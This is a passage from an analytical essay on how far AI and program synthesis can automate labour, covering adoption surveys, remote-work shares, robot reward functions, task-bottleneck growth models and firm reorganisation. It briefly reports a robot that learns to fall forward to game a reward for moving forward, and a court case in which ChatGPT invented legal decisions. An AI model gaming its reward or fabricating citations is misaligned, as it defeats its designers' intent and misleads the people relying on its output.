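Surveys of workers mostly measure how many people use AI, and that number can be high even if AI has automated very little work. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Monroe, 2026) describes a nationally representative survey of how American workers are adopting generative AI in their jobs. A clerk who asks a chatbot to soften an email to a supplier counts as a user in such a survey, although she still does all her own tasks. According to *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* (Potts, 2026), Federal Reserve Bank of St.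 Louis research on workplace adoption has found that, for now, the reality falls short of the industry's claims.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census question. Large firms are adopting AI faster. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Firms may need longer to benefit, or they may be spending the savings on checking and reorganisation.

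Software gives the clearest comparison between how much work people do and how much they deliver. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. With a 180% increase, each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before.

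Coding is the occupation where program synthesis is strongest, yet a near-tripling of coding activity produced a much smaller rise in finished products. We would expect this if writing code had become much easier but deciding what to build, reviewing it and getting people to use it had not. Some of the extra activity may also be code of little value. The gap could well be wider in occupations where work is harder to check.

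Employment figures show an effect on one group, young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. In *No Widespread Displacement*, an August 2026 update to their earlier work, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Junior staff often do the well-specified tasks that agents handle best, so the gap could be an early sign of automation. It could also reflect other changes in the same occupations, such as technology firms cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic.

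Agents may be able to do the work even though wider job losses haven't appeared, since firms take time to change and can use an agent's output to do more instead of employing fewer people. But the 41.3% figure covers only selected freelance projects, so a forecaster can't take it to mean that firms have already automated anything close to that share of labour.

### None of these systems is a narrow program writer

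Every leading system on these benchmarks is a broad foundation model in a scaffold. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the index's current leader as a model for coding, finance and the sciences. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls the model "almost" AGI, defining AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer. The scores therefore measure what increasingly general systems can do, and aren't a direct test of whether a narrow program writer could do the same work.

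Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI that could automate all current remote work, and hadn't merely learned the index's sample of it, would probably have many of the same general mental skills as people and could take on new jobs as they appeared. If they are right, a near-perfect score on the index would be evidence that general intelligence had arrived first. Their argument is weaker for a system that does only half of the work, because that could be the easier half.

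The index is also a poor test of task programs. Each project is a single commission, so a program written for it might run only once. A low score wouldn't show that program synthesis fails on repetitive work such as payroll or invoice matching, where it would be most useful.

A direct test would use recurring tasks. Researchers could collect two years of cases for each of several hundred office tasks, have a program writer build and test a program for each task on the first year's cases, and then remove the general model. The programs would have to handle the second year's cases by themselves, and the researchers would record how many hours people had spent on specifications and repairs. The AgentSWE benchmark comes closest to this test, but the agents built in it can still call a foundation model, so even a high score wouldn't show that a narrow program could do the job alone.

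## Physical work, human-facing work and the tasks that hold back the rest

The benchmarks of office work test only what a person can do at a computer. In the United States, roughly half of all pay goes to jobs that must be done in a particular place, such as counting stock in a warehouse. Software could therefore do every desk job and still leave most labour to people.

### How much work software can reach

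In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) used surveys of what American workers do in their jobs. They classed an occupation as impossible to do at home if, for example, its workers were outdoors every day or operating vehicles was a very important part of the job. The remaining occupations accounted for 37% of American jobs and, assuming every job has the same hours, 46% of wages. When they instead judged each occupation by hand, they got 32% of jobs and 42% of wages.

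They call the 37% an upper bound, because they looked only for features that make working entirely from home impossible and ignored many that make it difficult. They classify 98% of teachers as able to work from home, as many were doing in April 2020. Without teachers, the share falls to about 31% of jobs.

Matthew Barnett, who criticised Drexler's model, later counted tasks instead of jobs for Epoch AI. He had GPT-4o label every task in the same government database and checked a small sample himself. GPT-4o labelled 34% of tasks as remote, but the top five listed tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations. Barnett suspects that the pandemic lowered people's standards for what counts as doing a job from home.

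| Measure | Remote share | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 34% | Epoch AI |
| Occupations whose five most important tasks are all remote | 13% | Epoch AI |
| Jobs, and hours if all jobs are equally long | 32–37% | Dingel and Neiman |
| Pay | 42–46% | Dingel and Neiman |

Automating all remote jobs would fall short of "most labour" on every one of these measures, though it would come close on pay, at 46%. That figure leaves out desk work inside other jobs, such as a nurse's record-keeping. If programs did all the remote jobs and 8% of the work in the rest, measured by pay, they would pass one half. If specifying and maintaining the programs cost 15% of the wage bill, they would have to do about 35% of the rest instead.

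The assumption that programs can do all remote work is also generous. In the clerk's job, tasks with a good verifier took up 55% of the week. If the same share held for every remote job, programs could do the work that earns about 25% of American pay.

The answer also depends on the place. In San Jose, remote jobs make up 51% of employment and 66% of wages. In Mexico and Turkey they make up less than 25% of employment, so automating most of the world's labour would depend much more on machines that can handle objects than automating most of San Jose's would.

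### Programs that control robots

A language model can write the program that a robot follows. In *Code as Policies* (2022), Liang, Huang and colleagues at Google gave a model a small library of functions for a robot arm. One function might return the position of a named object, and another might pick up an object and put it somewhere else. If asked to line up blocks beside a bowl, the model would write a few lines of Python that find the blocks, work out the spacing and call the pick-and-place function for each block. If its program used a function that didn't exist, the model could write that function too.

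The result is an ordinary task program that the firm can read and test. But it can only combine skills the robot already has. If the vision function can't distinguish a cracked valve from a sound one, a program that relies on it can't sort the valves.

Program synthesis can also help a robot learn new skills. Robots often learn in simulation by trial and error, guided by a reward function, which is code that scores each attempt. Good reward functions are hard to write, because a robot rewarded only for moving forward may learn to fall forward. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the simulator's code and a description of the task. GPT-4 wrote a batch of reward functions, the system trained a controller with each, and GPT-4 used the results to write a better batch. Its reward functions beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks.

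This works well because the simulator checks results quickly and inexpensively. A 2024 follow-up, *DrEureka*, also used the model to choose how to vary the simulator's physics, so that the controller would work on a real robot. It trained a four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball.

Both approaches have continued. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* report (2025) tested a model that controlled a two-armed robot by writing code. In simulation, it succeeded about half the time without demonstrations and about two thirds of the time with a few. In 2026, the hyperagents improved their own method of writing reward functions, also in simulation.

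However, much of the recent progress in handling objects has come from models that turn camera images directly into movements. In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested one called π0.5 by having it tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, with mixed success. Such a model learns from a large collection of demonstrations and does many jobs without a separate program for each. If robots mainly improve this way, automating physical work would only weakly support the claim about program synthesis.

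### What is harder outside the laboratory

A simulator can score a walking robot in seconds because engineers understand the physics of rigid legs on flat ground quite well. They know much less about how a torn bag of washers will spill. A warehouse receives thousands of objects that differ in weight, stiffness and packaging, and a robot often has to touch one to learn how it behaves. A failed attempt may also break the object, whereas a failed program wastes only a little computing time.

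A small gain in reliability can also greatly reduce how much human help a robot needs. Suppose a robot unpacks a part every ten seconds, or 2,880 in an eight-hour shift, and each mistake takes a colleague three minutes to fix. At a 99% success rate, the robot makes about 29 mistakes per shift, which take nearly an hour and a half to fix, so one person can look after five robots. At 99.9%, the same person can look after about 55.

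Hardware adds a cost that software doesn't have. 10,000 firms can use copies of one invoice program, but 10,000 warehouses need 10,000 robots. Suppose a robot costs $100,000, lasts five years and needs $10,000 of upkeep a year, for a total of $30,000 a year. If it works half as fast as a person who costs $45,000 a year, a firm running one shift a day needs two robots to match that worker, at $60,000 a year. If the robot runs for two shifts a day, it can do the same work for $30,000. A small workshop that needs it for an hour a day would never recover the cost.

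Cheaper program writing does little to automate physical work. Self-improving software might design better controllers and robots, but factories would still have to build the robots. Barnett wrote in 2025 that robots able to fully clean an ordinary suburban house still appeared to be years away.

### Work that law, liability or preference keeps with people

Some work may stay with people even if machines can do it. In August 2025, Illinois enacted a law that bars AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, however well it performs. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work.

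Liability can preserve part of a job even when no rule bans automating it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief containing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. He said that using a reliable AI tool was not improper in itself, but that lawyers have to ensure their filings are accurate. A lawyer who may have to pay for a program's mistakes has good reason to read the brief it drafts.

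Chess is the clearest case of a preference for human performers. IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and ordinary software has since become far stronger than any human player. People still follow human tournaments, and sponsors pay for them, because the audience wants to see people play.

Each case shows a real mechanism but gives little evidence of how large its effect is. Professional chess is a tiny share of the wage bill, and nobody has established that patients feel the same way about nurses. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, doubts that people would keep such preferences if AI offered a much better service. He asks whether parents would refuse a sick child an excellent AI diagnosis because it lacked a human touch. Many probably wouldn't, though the example is less relevant to an elderly person who mostly wants company. Legislators can also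 repeal a ban, particularly once voters see other states getting cheap treatment.

### How a few tasks can limit total output

Suppose each unit of output takes ten hours of work, in fixed proportions across tasks, and machines take over eight of those hours at no cost. Each unit still needs two hours of human work. If everybody moves to the remaining tasks, the same workforce can produce at most five times as much, however good the machines become. If nobody moves, output doesn't rise, because the people doing the last two hours were already busy.

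In practice, people can partly make up for a shortage of one thing with more of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is roughly how many per cent the ratio of two quantities changes when their relative price changes by 1%. Fixed proportions mean that σ is zero. Below one, each task remains a bottleneck in the sense that unlimited amounts of the others can't replace it. A standard production function of this kind, leaving out weights, is

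Y = (Σ Xᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Xᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done and Y is total output.

Suppose people do all the work at first, and machines then provide unlimited amounts of every task except a share h. In this model, output rises by a factor of

(1/h)^(σ/(1−σ))

if workers stay where they are, and by (1/h)^(1/(1−σ)) if they all move to the remaining tasks. The table also gives results for h = 54%, the share of pay outside remote jobs.

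| σ | A fifth stays human, nobody moves | A fifth stays human, everybody moves | 54% stays human, nobody moves | 54% stays human, everybody moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 10 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 25 | 1.9 | 3.4 |

The columns in which everybody moves are optimistic, since an accountant can't become an electrician in a week.

In a preliminary draft of *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) set the elasticity σ at 0.3. They note that computing power has grown enormously since 2000 while the share of income paid for computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%, as would be expected if the elasticity were low. With σ at 0.3, unlimited automation of everything software now does, about 2% of GDP, would add less than 1% to output. Unlimited automation of cognitive work worth a third of GDP would add about 19% (their draft gives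 18%) if other inputs stayed the same.

Barnett thinks the bottleneck is much weaker. Even with σ at 0.5 and half the displaced workers moving, he estimates that automating remote work would double American GDP. He prefers a σ of around 10, which would increase GDP more than tenfold. His main evidence is that output fell only about 9% in early 2020, although roughly a third of workers had moved online.

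That evidence doesn't support such a high value. The work that moved online was the easiest to move, and government spending supported the economy at the same time. Video appointments can replace some in-person consultations, but that doesn't show that more of them could replace an operation. Some in-person work can disappear without robots, as when online shopping replaces a cashier, so the true figure for remote and physical work as a whole could be well above 0.3. But we can't infer from the pandemic what would happen if remote work became a thousand times more plentiful.

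These limits on output don't prevent programs from doing most of the base year's work. If machines took over 80% of tasks and output only doubled, most labour would still have been automated. The limits affect how much richer society becomes and what the remaining workers earn.

### What the remaining workers earn

When σ is below one, people spend a smaller share of their income on things as they get cheaper. Suppose σ is 0.5 and workers do a fifth of the tasks, while machines do the rest. If machines and workers produce the same amount per task, workers get 20% of all income. If machines produce 16 times as much per task, the workers' share rises to 80%, and at 100 times it is about 96%.

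Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, weigh this effect against the spread of automation. Automating more tasks raises the machines' share of income, while making more of what machines already produce lowers it. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. People eventually have almost no tasks left but still earn about two thirds of all income, because pay for those few tasks has risen enormously.

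This is one possible path, and the economists say they don't know enough about automation to predict which effect will be larger. It also doesn't mean that every worker does well. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates that only about 1% of American jobs are completely open to automation, but that AI could do 90–99% of the work in jobs that make up more than a quarter of employment. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* asks whether the final tenth of such a job would expand to fill the day or whether fewer people would be employed to do it. If AI does 90% of a lawyer's work and she spends all her time on the rest, she can handle ten times as many cases. The profession keeps its size only if clients want ten times as much legal work.

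Demand does sometimes grow when a service becomes cheaper to provide. Narayanan notes that cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and employed more tellers. But demand for invoice matching depends on how many invoices there are, and no firm will want ten times as many invoices because matching them has become cheap.

### Small effects soon, and possibly none of the old limits later

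The economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gives one of the lowest forecasts of AI's effect on growth. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect within ten years, about 4.6%, by an average cost saving of about 14%. This gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his figures and estimated 0.7 points a year, about ten times as much.

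Acemoglu's estimate of 4.6% of tasks now looks too low. He started with the roughly 20% of tasks that researchers thought AI could affect, then assumed that only 23% of these would be worth automating within the decade. The 23% comes from Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision, which used engineering costs from before coding agents. His method is sound for small changes, but if program synthesis makes most of those tasks worth automating, the same multiplication gives a much larger result.

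Jones and Tonetti also estimate a slow acceleration, using a model in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and explodes around 2060.

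The second case starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so it doesn't describe the present economy. The first relies on a weak measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks had become automated in each period. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but if automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that figure drops to 0.1. Their more general point is easier to defend. They argue that growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the bottlenecks, and Jones (2026) repeats this in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

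Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, looks further ahead and concludes that labour's share of income falls to zero. He assumes that a finite amount of computing power can do any kind of work, including physical and social work, and that computing power grows without limit. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, then can't stay with people forever. As everything else expands, the shortage of human work makes it worth using computers for these tasks too. After that, an hour of work is worth only the computing it saves:

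wage = A × C

where C is the computing power needed to replace the worker and A is the value of a unit of computing.

Under this rule, wages stay above zero, and Restrepo expects them to be higher on average than before, but they stop growing with the economy. He cites estimates that a human brain does between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. At the upper figure, replacing eight billion people would take 8 × 10²⁷ operations a second. If the world's computers could do 10³⁰, wages would make up less than 1% of income.

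The difference between this result and the weak-link models is whether machines can eventually do every essential task at a finite cost. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes if they can, but if 3% of tasks stay human forever, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. In their slower case, the two growth paths are almost identical for 75 years, so growth statistics won't settle the question soon. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's assumption and finds that labour keeps a positive share of income if some essential physical tasks would take unlimited computing.

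Restrepo in effect assumes artificial general intelligence, which he defines as the ability to do all human work with computers. Until it exists, people will probably still do some essential tasks, so the weak-link models are the better guide to what self-improving program synthesis could do.

Even in Restrepo's economy, people may keep a good deal of work. He calls work supplementary if the economy can keep growing without more of it, and suggests hospitality, design and customer support as possible examples. Computers could do this work but may be worth more elsewhere. Such work wouldn't count towards the automatable share of the wage bill, because people would do it more cheaply than machines. Fortune (2026) reports this as a finding that most human work won't be automated, which is stronger than Restrepo's statement that much of today's work may never be automated.

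### How quickly firms could change

Narayanan expects firms to need decades to adapt to AI, as factories did with electric power. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he divides the process into better models, products built on them, early use, and the reorganisation of work. He thinks the last step is the slowest and has hardly begun, even in software. The first factory owners to buy electric generators put them where the steam engine had been and gained little. Large gains came only when owners rearranged the factory around the assembly line and changed how they trained and hired workers.

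The clerk's firm could make the same mistake by buying a program for each of her tasks and changing nothing else. Suppliers would still send paper invoices, the warehouse would still count by hand, and managers would still approve payments on Fridays. The programs would save some of her time, but most of the delays would remain.

A new firm doesn't have to reorganise anything. Reed cites the writer David Oks's argument that AI is more likely to displace workers through fully automated new firms than through existing firms that adopt it. Reed adds that AI companies might do best to enter industries themselves and run the whole business. A manufacturer founded this way could accept only electronic invoices from the start and never hire a clerk.

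How much faster this would be depends on how quickly such firms win customers. If they begin with 1% of an industry, they reach half of it in under six years if their share doubles every year, and in about 18 years if it grows by 25% a year. Growth in software and customer support could be near the faster rate, since a new supplier can serve many customers without building much. A new hospital or airline needs licences, buildings and trained staff, and customers may be slow to trust it with their lives.

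Narayanan wants policy to prevent firms that AI owns and runs, because he thinks they would damage human dignity and democratic government even if the AI behaved well. His objection isn't evidence that such firms would fail, and a person could still own a firm that employs almost nobody.

The case for new firms has little evidence so far. Reed gives no example of an automated firm that has taken a large share of an industry, and his source for the idea is also an argument. Narayanan gives several historical examples, but the new technology could not do the reorganising itself in any of them. A program writer that could redesign a firm's procedures, move its records and test the result would shorten the reorganisation, which is the slowest step. It would also need to understand how the firm works, including the parts that nobody has written down.
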